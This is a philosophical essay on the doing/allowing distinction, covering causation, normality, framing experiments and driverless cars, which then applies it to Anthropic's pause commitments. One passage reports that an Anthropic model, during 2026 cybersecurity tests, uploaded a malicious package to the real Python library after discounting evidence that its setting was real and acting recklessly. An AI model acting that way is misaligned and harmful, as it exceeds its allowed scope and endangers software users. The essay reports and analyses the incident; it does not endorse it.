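Much earlier, in *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré addressed a version of this problem. They asked why people say a spark caused a fire and treat the oxygen as a mere condition, although the fire needed both. Their answer is that oxygen is normally there and the spark is not. If a fire started because oxygen leaked into laboratory equipment that is normally kept free of it, we would say the leak caused the fire.

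Absences make it harder to pick out a cause because there are so many of them. Suppose Barry promised to water Alice's plant, didn't, and the plant died. If his failure caused the plant's death because watering would have saved it, then so did the failure of everyone else who could have watered it. If absences never cause anything, Barry's failure didn't cause the death either. The philosopher Sarah McGrath proposed that an omission causes an event only if the omitted act would have been a normal way of preventing it. Watering the plant was normal for Barry because he had promised to do it, but not for a stranger. McGrath accepts that this makes causation partly a matter of norms.

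"Normal" could mean any of three things in these discussions:

- It may mean what usually happens. Actors usually turn up, and bedrooms usually contain oxygen.
- It may mean what a norm requires. The norm can be moral or legal, or it can come from a promise, an institution's rules or the way a thing is supposed to work.
- It may mean what would have happened without the agent.

*Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) describes an experiment that separates what is usual from what is permitted. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both usually do. One Monday an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. People rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each person had caused the problem, and the average was 5.2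 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant. The two differed only in whether they were allowed to take a pen, since both had done something usual and the problem would not have arisen if either had left the pens alone.

Breaking a rule seems to affect causal judgements even without blame. To check whether people simply wanted to blame the professor, Hitchcock and Knobe wrote a story in which someone breaks a rule and the result is good. A doctor approves a drug that hospital policy forbids for kidney problems, a pharmacist also signs the form, as he should, and the patient recovers. In a questionnaire given to 3,422 people, including 327 philosophers, readers were still more willing to name the doctor's decision as a cause than the pharmacist's, although nobody could blame the doctor for a recovery.

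What usually happens matters too. In a story by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, a driver runs a red light and kills Mr Jones on his way home. In the version where Jones had left work early, readers tended to say "if only he had left at his regular time". In the version where he had taken an unusual scenic route, they tended to wish he had taken his regular one. Hitchcock and Knobe suggest that people combine frequency and rules into a single sense of how normal something is, because each is a rough guide to the other. Woollard's presuppositions may well be a mixture of this kind. That would cause no problem in the bedroom case, where frequency and rules agree, but it gives no clear answer when they conflict. The experiments also tested judgments about what caused something, and a person can be a cause of harm that she merely allows.

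### What would have happened anyway

The philosopher Alan Donagan used the third meaning, asking what would have happened if the agent had left nature alone at that moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this to mean something like being asleep or in a trance. On his account, if the harm would still have happened, the agent allowed it. Bennett thought that rival analyses of the distinction were most plausible when read as attempts to state either Donagan's analysis or his own.

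Donagan's test handles the case that gave Bennett's trouble. If Henry were asleep in the room where dust is settling on the circuit, the bomb would still go off, so Henry allows the explosion by sitting still. Bennett replied with a case in which Henry's hand is about to jerk in a spasm and hit an alarm button, but he holds it still. The alarm would have sounded if he had lost control of himself, so on Donagan's test he keeps the alarm silent. Bennett thinks he merely refrains from setting it off. The counterexample isn't decisive, because a man who fights down a spasm does seem to be doing something.

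The assassin whose colleague will shoot if he hesitates is a bigger problem for the test, since his victim would have died without him. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard suggests keeping the test but applying it to the agent's behaviour instead of the harm. If the assassin had never existed, it would be false that he pulled the trigger, so pulling it was an action. If he instead makes a daisy chain and leaves the killing to his colleague, the relevant fact is that he didn't stop his colleague, which would also have been true if he had never existed. Used this way, the test helps to distinguish actions from inactions, but it doesn't show which absences are abnormal.

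Bennett also warned against drawing moral comfort from this baseline. You are not responsible for a disaster in a world without you, but that doesn't mean you are free of responsibility in a world where you could have prevented it and chose not to.

### The actor who is usually absent

Suppose an actor has a contract to appear at every matinee but has missed most of them this season. If "normal" means usual, he allows the audience's disappointment, but if it means what a norm requires, he does harm, because his contract requires him to be there. On Donagan's test he also allows it, because he would have been absent even if he had slept through the afternoon, yet it still seems right to say that he spoiled the matinee.

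Other cases divide the three meanings differently. Woollard's Notre Dame reviewer imagines that Peter, an astronaut on Mars, is the only person who knows about an underground pocket of breathable air. His enemy Paul is trapped there with an empty tank, and Peter sucks the oxygen out. Everyone assumes that there is no oxygen on Mars, so its absence surprises nobody, but Peter plainly kills Paul. Applying each meaning in turn gives these results:

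| Case | What usually happens | What a norm requires | Without the agent | Most natural verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reliable actor stays away | Doing | Doing | Allowing | Doing |
| An unreliable actor stays away | Allowing | Doing | Allowing | Probably doing |
| Bob pumps out a bedroom's oxygen | Doing | Doing | Doing | Doing |
| Peter empties the air pocket | Allowing | Unclear | Doing | Doing |
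| A man doesn't light his neighbour's furnace | Doing | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing |
| Parents don't feed their child | Doing | Doing | Allowing | Allowing |

None of the three meanings fits every case. Frequency fits worst, and it errs in both directions. Quinn's helpful man has always lit the old man's furnace, so the whole street may expect him to. If that made his absence substantial, he would violate a duty not to kill his neighbour by rushing off to save five friends, simply because he had done the favour so often.

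The reviewer makes a related point about a town where everybody is expected to go to church. One resident never goes and doesn't want to. If his staying at home leads to some harm, it might count as doing harm, and a ban on doing harm would then require him to go. Woollard defends the distinction partly by arguing that such a ban leaves people free to use their bodies as they like, but here it would restrict that freedom.

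### When killing becomes common

Blair's objection to Woollard also starts from frequency. In his example, one side in a war has used fuel-air bombs for years. These bombs suck the oxygen out of the air, and people there are no longer surprised when someone suffocates. Then someone sets off another bomb, and more people suffocate. On Woollard's account, if the lack of oxygen no longer contradicts what people presuppose, the bomber merely allows these deaths. Blair thinks, surely rightly, that the bomber does harm whatever people expect. He raises the same problem for stabbings in a place where they happen regularly.

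Woollard could reply that a presupposition can survive common exceptions. Even in this war zone, nearly every room contains oxygen on nearly every day, and anyone explaining the deaths would mention that the oxygen had gone. This answers the case as Blair describes it. But suppose the bombing gets so bad that everyone carries an air tank and nobody assumes that a room is breathable. The town is then like Mars, and the presupposition has gone, even though the bomber's conduct is no better than it was on the first day.

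Blair's other example is weaker. In a case from Woollard's book, a woman fed up with car thieves removes the brake cable from her own car, and a thief crashes it and dies. Woollard argues that she does harm because people take brakes for granted. Blair imagines a neighbourhood where owners regularly remove their brake cables and thieves, who know this, steal the cars anyway. He thinks the woman still does harm, but that is less obvious than in the bomb case because the cable is hers and the thief knows the risk. If parked cars there seldom had brakes, she would look more like someone who leaves her car unfit to drive.

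Sneddon (2021), in *Scottish dentistry and broken promises*, reaches a conclusion similar to Blair's about the account as a whole. He objects that an absence can belong in a harmful sequence even when it fits the local community's presuppositions. He adds that when an absence does contradict them, the contradiction may not be why it belongs in the sequence. Peter's air pocket is an example of the first problem. The bedroom may be an example of the second, since the sleeper would also die in a community with different assumptions.

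### Does a normative reading help?

A natural repair is to treat presuppositions as being about how things ought to be. On this view, the bomber does harm because rooms ought to contain breathable air, however often someone bombs them. The unreliable actor also does harm, because actors ought to keep their contracts even if they often break them. The man with the furnace does not do harm unless he owed his neighbour the service.

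It is hard to say which kind of "ought" this is. If the air ought to be there because nobody should suffocate other people, we have used the wrongness of killing to decide that this was a killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against building morality into the distinction in this way. If doing harm is worse by definition, the question of whether it is worse becomes trivial. Such a definition also misclassifies killing in self-defence and letting one's children starve. If every broken duty made an absence substantial, anyone who wrongly left a child to drown in a pond would have done harm to the child. We would then need to know how strict the duty to rescue is before using the distinction, which was supposed to help us work that out.

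We can avoid the circle by counting only norms that we can identify without first asking who harmed whom. A theatre contract, a promise and the proper working of a machine would qualify. This resembles Woollard's rule about barriers, which excludes claims based on need. The restricted reading gives the right answer about both actors. It still seems too broad, because it would count a lifeguard who skips his shift as having drowned a swimmer, and the same problem arises for parents, who also have a recognised role. It also has trouble with the bomb, because the oxygen in the air doesn't depend on a contract or rota.

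Perhaps people have a claim to the air they are breathing, much as they do to the blood in their veins. The bomber would then do harm by taking something that belonged to his victims, and the rule about ownership would explain the verdict without appealing to what is normal. That seems the best answer to Blair, but it means that normal presuppositions explain much less than Woollard intended.

There is also evidence that an absence can matter causally without being abnormal in any sense. *Absence and Abnormality* argues that "double-prevention mechanisms", in which one thing stops another from preventing a result, are counterexamples to McGrath's proposal and others like it. A gun that fires by releasing a catch seems to be such a counterexample, because the catch is supposed to be out of the way once someone pulls the trigger, and it usually is.

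Camilla Colombo accepts that the classification mixes facts with norms. Her doctoral thesis, *The Doing/Allowing Distinction* (2018), builds on Hitchcock's idea of a self-contained causal network. Roughly, a network is self-contained if we can explain why things departed from their default course without looking outside it. An agent does harm if the harm depends on her within such a network, and allows it if the network is not self-contained. People's expectations about what will happen and what should happen help to fix the defaults. Colombo concludes that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, but that in some cases there is no fact of the matter about whether someone did harm. That second conclusion fits the case of the unreliable actor rather well, but it would be a poor answer about the bomber.

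### Six hundred lives and two descriptions

If a baseline determines what counts as doing harm, describing the baseline differently might change people's minds. In the early 1980s Kahneman and Tversky asked two groups to choose between treatment plans for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The plans had the same outcomes for both groups but were worded differently.

| Wording | Certain plan | Risky plan | Chose certain plan | Chose risky plan |
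|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% | 28% |
| Dying | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% | 78% |

Kahneman and Tversky explain this by saying that people mind a loss more than they mind missing a gain. On their account, people given the "saving" version start from 600 deaths and see 200 survivors as a gain, while people given the "dying" version start from no deaths and see 400 deaths as a loss. Critics such as Tamara Horowitz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong have used results like these against the doctrine of doing and allowing. Our intuitions about the doctrine may only reflect this attitude to losses. If so, and if a change of wording can reverse them, they are poor evidence for a moral principle.

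The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two replies from Kamm. In the first, you are driving five healthy people to get anti-venom before a plague of poisonous snakes reaches the town. You will be too late unless you drive over a healthy person who is blocking the road. All six stand to lose their lives, so nobody's death is merely a missed gain, but you still may not run the one person over. This is a good reason to think that the distinction between doing and allowing isn't just the distinction between losses and missed gains.

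Her second reply is that the correct baseline does not depend on wording. The baseline is what would happen if the agent did not intervene, except where something else would cause the harm anyway. Without treatment 600 people die, so the certain plan saves 200 and kills nobody, however a questionnaire describes it. Colombo (2018) objects in *Doing, allowing, gains, and losses* that this reply works only if we already accept a particular account of doing and allowing. Colombo is right, and the absent actor is a reason to doubt that account, since he would have been missing from the stage if he had done nothing.

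Colombo also suggests a different explanation for the experiment, that the wording changes how people classify the choice. In the "dying" version, choosing the certain plan feels like causing 400 deaths, and people will take risks to avoid causing deaths. In the "saving" version, it feels like rescuing 200 people while allowing others to die, and people prefer a safe rescue. Both this and the original explanation fit the percentages. Kahneman and Tversky asked people which plan they preferred, not whether they would be doing harm, so we can't tell from their figures which explanation is right.

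In a later article, *Doing, Allowing, Framing* (2024), Colombo defends the distinction as a moral heuristic for finding people especially responsible for a harm. She thinks it is reliable in standard cases and less so in unusual or underdescribed ones. That is a reason to trust our reactions to Bob and the boulder more than those to an untried policy.

### Moral opinions come first

People's moral views can also affect the classification directly. Fiery Cushman, Joshua Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) found in two experiments that people were more likely to describe behaviour as doing rather than allowing if they thought it morally bad. David Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues (2020) concluded from their experiments that normative features determine which description people choose in end-of-life cases.

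The runaway-cart surveys fit this pattern, since far more readers said John did harm by removing the rock when he knew the danger to Tom than when he did not.

Cushman and his colleagues don't regard their finding as a special problem for the distinction, because moral opinions also affect what people count as a cause or as intentional. If presuppositions are partly about norms, some of this influence is legitimate. An absent actor's contract is a good reason to say he spoiled the show. John's knowledge is different because it has no bearing on what anyone took for granted about the rock.

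This creates a risk of circular argument in politics as well as in philosophy. Someone who already opposes a policy is more likely to describe its bad effects as harm the government has done, and that description can then look like an independent reason to oppose the policy.

### Driverless cars and missing conventions

New technology makes it even harder to say what counts as normal. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard (2023) doubts that our existing concepts settle whether a driverless car does harm or allows it.

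Woollard begins with ordinary cars. Suppose your car skids towards a pedestrian and you are too frightened to swerve. We would say that you did harm, even though you didn't move, because we treat the car as an extension of your body. We wouldn't say you did harm if you stood on a hill and let a log roll into your enemy, even if you wanted him to be hurt. Woollard thinks the rule about cars may rest partly on a convention so familiar that we no longer notice it. Even if it does, you really do harm the pedestrian.

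Nobody has quite this relation to a driverless car. Some philosophers think such cars are closer to natural disasters than to agents, while Christian List argues that they could be designed to be morally responsible. Sven Nyholm thinks there may be no clear answer yet. Woollard says we may need conventions about when an owner, user or programmer counts as doing what the car does. We might also decide to treat the car itself as an agent. The answer will depend partly on what kinds of cars people build and how much control humans keep over them.

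She doesn't think every convention is acceptable. Suppose a driverless car is taking a dying passenger to hospital along a narrow road, and a pedestrian is trapped in front of it. The car must stop, just as a human driver would have to, as she also argues in a shorter piece, *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* The simplest explanation is that driving on would do harm to the pedestrian. A convention under which driving on didn't count as doing harm would be a bad one, however widely people accepted it.

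A society has more choice about what a driverless car may allow. In a case from Geoff Keeling, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. A driverless car can brake, and the crowd dies, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him and saving the crowd. Keeling thinks requiring the car to intervene would be too demanding. Woollard answers that if the car is empty, it is hard to see who the requirement would be too demanding for. A human driver may refuse many rescues because her body belongs to her, but a car has no such claim to its own. Leaving aside whether killing the motorcyclist would be permissible, a society could require driverless cars to intervene as one condition of allowing them on the road.

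A condition like this could also change what counts as normal. Once everyone assumed that empty cars would step in, a car that only braked would resemble the actor who stayed at home, and its failure to step in might count as doing harm. Woollard does not draw this conclusion, but her rule about presuppositions seems to support it. If so, the same braking would allow the deaths before the convention took hold and cause them afterwards.

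## A safety-focused developer stops alone: Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, promised in 2023 to stop building more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise, partly because it thought stopping alone could make the world less safe. Its reasoning is a version of the shield argument, the claim that slowing a safety-focused developer exposes people to harm from less careful ones. If the argument is right, a careful company that stops is rather like Bob when he drives away the car that shelters Victor. People disagree about whether Anthropic is that careful, and some critics think it has made AI more dangerous.

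### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's pause commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. A later version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless the company had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The company would pause both development and deployment if the safeguards weren't ready in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a group that studies AI governance.

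The policy paired dangerous abilities with protections. For example, once a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make and use biological weapons, Anthropic had to guard it against misuse and against theft by non-state attackers. The company called these protections ASL-3 and activated them in May 2025. It left the higher levels largely undefined, including those for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI research.

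METR, the non-profit that introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies, saw early on that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones moved ahead as fast as they could. It therefore suggested an escape clause that would let a company carry on if it thought its rivals' progress created an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else to prevent this, including pressing hard for regulation. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

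So the shield argument was there from the beginning, but a company that used METR's clause had to admit it was doing something dangerous. Anthropic could also revise its commitments under its policy if other developers didn't make similar ones.

### Why it withdrew the promise

The main reason, given in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that the danger to society depends on what all the developers do. If one paused to install safeguards while the others went on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

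Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons when it announced the change. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't establish that the risk was high either. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet meet its highest standard for protecting a model against theft, and that meeting it would probably take help from national security agencies.

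Supporters of the rewrite inside Anthropic went further, arguing that if the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop work. They thought this would badly hurt the company and do the public little good. Staff therefore felt pressure to find that models were below the line. A pause that began while the evidence was still unclear might look like a false alarm, and some rivals close behind would treat it as an opportunity rather than a warning. These supporters accepted that stopping alone to raise the alarm might one day be the best choice, but they didn't want the company to commit to it in advance. They also thought the change accurately showed regulators that nobody can leave AI safety to the companies.

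The point about pressure on staff is good. A promise works badly when the people who made it also decide whether its conditions have been met, and would lose a fortune by deciding yes. But that is at least as good a reason to let outsiders decide as it is to drop the promise.

Anthropic's remaining promise is narrower. It will delay development in two situations, both involving models that can automate or greatly speed up AI research. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. It promises no delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is the case the shield argument is about.

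Some readers took version 3.0 to mean that the company would never stop alone. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July and adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even outside the two situations.

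Within months of withdrawing its promise to stop alone, Anthropic paused alone anyway. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had put off training its next model from November to January at the earliest. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. The delay could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it to help improve later ones.

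### Whose work is it?

Woollard hasn't written about AI companies, and nobody seems to have published an application of her test to one, so applying it to Anthropic means extending her account. Suppose that Anthropic stops for several years and a careless rival takes the lead. The rival's model helps someone to start an epidemic, which would not have happened if Anthropic had kept building. That last assumption is doubtful, but the shield argument needs it. The test then runs as follows:

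1. The relevant fact about Anthropic is that it didn't build its next model. Almost anything else it could have done with its time and money would also have made this true, so the fact is negative.
2. This fact bears on the epidemic because there was no careful model at the frontier. The rival therefore felt less pressure to match Anthropic's safeguards, and released a model with weak ones.
3. The rival's release is a positive fact, but Anthropic is connected to it only through the missing model. The absence of that model counts as part of the harmful sequence only if the victims had the right kind of claim to it. Anthropic's money, computers and paid staff would have produced it. The victims needed it, but Woollard doesn't count need.
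4. No unbroken chain of substantial facts runs from Anthropic to the epidemic, so Anthropic allows it.

The same verdict applies to Bob when the car he drives away is his own. If anything, Anthropic's position is easier to defend, because Bob's car was already standing in front of Victor and the next model doesn't exist yet. Switching off Claude and cancelling Anthropic's safety research would be more like pulling your own net away from a burning building, while only declining to train a new model is like not bringing a net out. Both merely allow harm, but pulling the net away is an action, and Woollard thinks that allowing harm by acting takes more justification than allowing it by not acting. The November delay only put off a new model, so it is like not bringing a net out.

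None of this shows that a careful company may always stop. Someone who can save a drowning child has to do it even if it means breaking both of their own legs, and an epidemic is much worse than one drowning. If Anthropic could reliably prevent a catastrophe by staying at the frontier, without endangering anyone, it would probably have a duty to stay. The shield argument is best understood as an appeal to a duty to rescue, and the difficulty is that this rescue may itself hurt somebody.

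### Promises, customers and reliance

A promise can create a claim that doesn't rest on need, but Anthropic's public commitments would change the verdict only if stopping would break them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop under certain conditions, so it could hardly let down anyone who relied on that promise by stopping. The two promises that remain in the current policy are also promises to delay. A competitor that spends heavily on safeguards because Anthropic has said it will match them could complain if Anthropic raced ahead, but not if it waited.

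Stopping would resemble taking Victor's car only if Anthropic had promised to keep building. The nearest thing to such a promise is a stated aim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay about the November delay, Amodei (2026) writes that the company was founded on the idea that it could reduce the overall risk from AI. But someone who announces that he hopes to protect a village does not give the villagers a claim on his labour by saying so.

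If Anthropic broke its contracts by shutting Claude down, it would wrong its customers, and some might suffer harm that Claude would have prevented. But as Barry reports Woollard's conditions, the victim's claim on a barrier isn't enough to make removing it count as doing harm when the barrier requires the continued use of the agent's own resources. Claude runs on computers that Anthropic pays for. On Woollard's account, the company would break its word and allow the harm, like Bob when he promises to leave his car where it is and then drives it away.

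Reliance is a more serious matter. Anthropic runs an opt-in service that searches open-source software for security flaws. Maintainers of this software are often short of time, and some may check less themselves because the service exists. If Anthropic closed it overnight, they might be worse off than if it had never opened. Lippert-Rasmussen and Woollard would both think closing the service harder to justify than never having offered it. His reason would partly be that the maintainers relied on it, and hers would be that closing it is an action. Woollard would probably add that Anthropic owed the maintainers notice, but she would still say that it merely allowed the harm. A pause in training new models doesn't raise this problem, because the service can keep using the old ones.

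Supporters of the rewrite, which withdrew the 2023 promise, admit that many people had understood the policy as binding the company, and that the company was responsible for this impression. Some of those people may have taken jobs at Anthropic, or defended it in public, because they thought it would stop, and they have a fair complaint. If Anthropic now trains a model without the safeguards it once promised, and the model injures someone, the broken promise makes this worse. But the company would have done the harm by building and running the model even if it had never promised anything.

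### Staff and chips that go elsewhere

A company that stops building models may free people and computer chips for its rivals. This could affect whether stopping counts as doing harm or allowing it, because a rival's use of those resources is a positive fact, not just the absence of a careful competitor.

If Anthropic stops and a rival gets its chips, whether Anthropic does harm or allows it depends on how the rival gets them. Suppose Anthropic sells the chips to a careless company, which then trains a dangerous model on them, and the model causes harm. The sale and the training are both positive facts, so Anthropic's connection to the harm no longer depends on an absence. Only the rival's own free decision might still separate Anthropic from the harm, and that raises a further difficulty, which is sharper when the rival is in another country.

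Now suppose that Anthropic cancels an order for chips, and the manufacturer sells them to the careless rival. Cancelling is also an action, but if the order had fallen through for another reason, such as a fire at a data centre, the rival would have got the chips whatever Anthropic did. The cancellation matters only because it removes Anthropic's own order, which was keeping the chips from the rival. On Woollard's account, Anthropic would therefore merely allow what followed.

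Staff are similar, except that the company doesn't own them. A company that lends engineers to a rival contributes to what the rival builds, but one that lays them off has only stopped employing them, and they decide where to go next. So if the leaders of a careful company want to stop, they would be wise to consider what happens to its equipment and staff, since some arrangements are better than others.

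Anthropic's delay suggests that a developer can stop without releasing many of either. Nolan reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. This also counts against part of the reasoning in version 3.0, where Anthropic feared that a responsible developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Its own pause came with a large increase in the number of people doing that research. A pause of several years would be different, since the company would eventually have less money to pay them. Investors didn't seem alarmed by the six-week pause. The company's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

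### When the company's own model does the damage

The shield argument compares harm from careless rivals with any harm the careful company does by continuing development. On Woollard's account, these two kinds of harm are not morally equivalent.

During cybersecurity tests in 2026, one of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of software for the programming language Python (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Suppose someone had installed the package and lost their files. The chain from the company to the damage would then be unbroken, because each fact in it is positive: Anthropic trained the model and ran the test, the model uploaded the package, the person installed it, and the package destroyed the files.

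Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected to the internet. A working barrier would have kept the package out of the library. The missing barrier doesn't make this a case of allowing harm, for the same reason as in Blair's landslide. Even if someone else had disconnected the barrier, the damage would still have depended on Anthropic's having trained the model and set it to work, so Anthropic contributed to the damage through more than the missing barrier.

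A model working on a task that its developer has set looks much more like the servant who carries in the poisoned food than like an independent rival, even though the model makes its own choices and Woollard leaves such cases largely open. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. An employer whose servant did an assigned job recklessly could hardly deny any connection to the damage. The case of a criminal who misuses Claude is less clear, since the harm passes through a decision that the company doesn't want and tries to prevent.

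So if Anthropic stops and a rival causes a catastrophe, Anthropic has allowed the harm, but if it continues and its own model causes one, it has done the harm. Its position is like that of the mountain rescue worker who could get two injured men to hospital by pushing a boulder onto Charlie, where saving two people did not justify killing one. If a company takes the doctrine seriously, it needs more than a small expected saving of lives to justify building dangerous systems to protect people from other dangerous systems.

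The rescue worker knows that the boulder will crush Charlie, whereas Anthropic's next model may never hurt anybody. If it doesn't, the company will have imposed a risk but done no harm. Ordinary morality allows people to impose many small risks on each other, such as by driving. How much this helps Anthropic's case depends on the size of the risk, and people who think advanced AI could kill everyone will not consider that risk comparable to that of driving.

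### "Someone else would have built it"

Developers often say that a dangerous system was coming anyway. Anthropic's current policy formally allows this sort of reasoning, which it calls "marginal risk analysis". The company can argue that its own models add relatively little to the dangers that other developers' models already create. If it relies on this argument to go ahead when the overall risk is high, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' models and precautions, and explain what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some oversight of the policy, must both approve.

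Even if the argument shows that a model makes little difference, it doesn't show that the company merely allows the harm its model causes. In a case Frances Howard-Snyder devised as an objection to Bennett, an assassin named Sassan shoots Victor, whom his colleague Baxter would have killed if Sassan hadn't. Sassan still kills Victor rather than merely allowing him to die. Howard-Snyder adds that Sassan could have shot Baxter instead.

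Most ways Sassan could have moved would have led to Victor's death, because Baxter would have fired if Sassan had scratched his nose or walked away. Bennett's test therefore implies that Sassan merely allowed Victor to die, even though Sassan shot him.

In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard changes Howard-Snyder's case by putting Baxter behind a bulletproof shield, so that nothing Sassan does can save Victor. If Sassan shoots Victor, he still kills him. This version fits the usual defence of building AI better than Howard-Snyder's, because the developers who offer that defence generally say they can't stop their rivals. Even if they are right, a developer whose model kills someone has still killed that person. Philosophers who study causation have long recognised cases like this, which they call pre-emption, where one cause brings about an effect and so prevents another cause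 from bringing it about a moment later.

Sassan might add that he is a better shot than Baxter, so Victor will suffer less. Careful developers say something similar about their models. This could be a good reason to prefer Sassan, and Victor himself might agree if he were certain to die. But it is an argument for a less painful killing, and Sassan would have to make it as someone who was going to kill, not as a bystander who had failed to stop Baxter.

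Anthropic's policy is fairly sensible in committing the company to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk from all developers' models. The absolute risk concerns the harm the company itself may do to people, which it should acknowledge even if the small marginal risk might excuse that harm.

### Lowering everyone's risk

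A better reply for the developer is that building carefully makes everyone safer in advance, including the people its own model might hurt. Amodei makes this kind of argument when he claims that Anthropic could reduce overall risk. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy a responsible developer's practices to compete with it for staff and customers.

The reply requires that continuing lower a given person's total risk of being killed. Let *r* be the chance that careless developers will kill her if the careful one stops, *s* the smaller chance that they will do so if it continues, and *a* the chance that the careful developer's own model would kill her. If the two dangers are independent, continuing gives her a total risk of *s* + *a*(1 − *s*), which is lower than *r* only when *a* is less than (*r* − *s*)/(1 − *s*). With invented figures of 10% for *r* and 7% for *s*,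 she is better off if *a* is below about 3.2%. If *a* is 1%, her total risk falls from 10% to about 7.9%.

If the company's model kills her, the company has still killed her, even if it had lowered her risk. Kagan's king left his queen better off on balance, but he still stabbed her in the thigh. The lower risk might justify what the company did. We accept vaccines on this basis, even though a vaccine may very occasionally kill someone who would never have caught the disease.

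If lower risk were enough by itself, however, it would justify acts that seem wrong. Before the accident on the mountain, none of the three men knew which of them would end up in front of the boulder. A rule that told rescuers to push it would have given each man a one in three chance of dying, and a rule against pushing it would have given each a two in three chance. All three had reason to prefer the first rule, but it still seems wrong to push the boulder onto Charlie. A defender of AI development can answer that the rescuer knows the push will kill Charlie, whereas nobody knows whom a new model will hurt, or whether it will hurt anyone, so the risk is still spread over everyone when the company acts. This makes the developer's case considerably stronger than the rescuer's, but not as strong as the case for a vaccine, because people who take a vaccine have usually agreed to it.

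The figures are also unknown, and Anthropic has an obvious stake in them. External reviewers will examine its published risk reports in some circumstances, but the company makes the final decision about going ahead.

Another problem is that Amodei compares the world with one in which Anthropic had never existed. Someone deciding whether the company should stop now needs to compare carrying on with stopping, and stopping wouldn't undo the company's past influence. If Anthropic's early work made the whole industry safer, that would show that founding it was a good idea, but not that training the next model is.

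### Does a careful developer protect anyone?

All of this assumes that Anthropic stands between the public and some harm. We can easily see whether a parked car stops a boulder, but a company's effect on its rivals is much harder to establish.

The best evidence that Anthropic has protected people is that others copied it. Anthropic says its main competitors, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of its first policy. Some companies also adopted filters like the ones Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and GovAI agrees with Anthropic that the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for these laws. The timing fits Anthropic's account, but METR had independently introduced the idea of such frameworks,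 so other companies might have adopted them without Anthropic's example.

Amodei says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but suspects that some candidates mention the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other companies a false idea of how much recruits care. If that false idea led to better safeguards, though, the safeguards would still protect people.

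Safety research is another plausible benefit, since competitors can use methods that Anthropic publishes. But the copied policies and published methods would both outlast a pause, just as a car that Bob has parked in front of Victor and given away would still be there after Bob went home.

Software security is the clearest case of protection that may depend on having powerful models. Alongside the scanning service for open-source software, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found. In November 2026, *Infosecurity Magazine* reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, which means about 4% of the total had been fixed. Each repair is a barrier, because an attacker using a careless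 company's model can no longer exploit that flaw. But the figures suggest a shortage of people to make repairs, and a more powerful model that finds flaws faster wouldn't obviously help with that. For now, Anthropic could protect more people by helping maintainers work through the list than by training another model.

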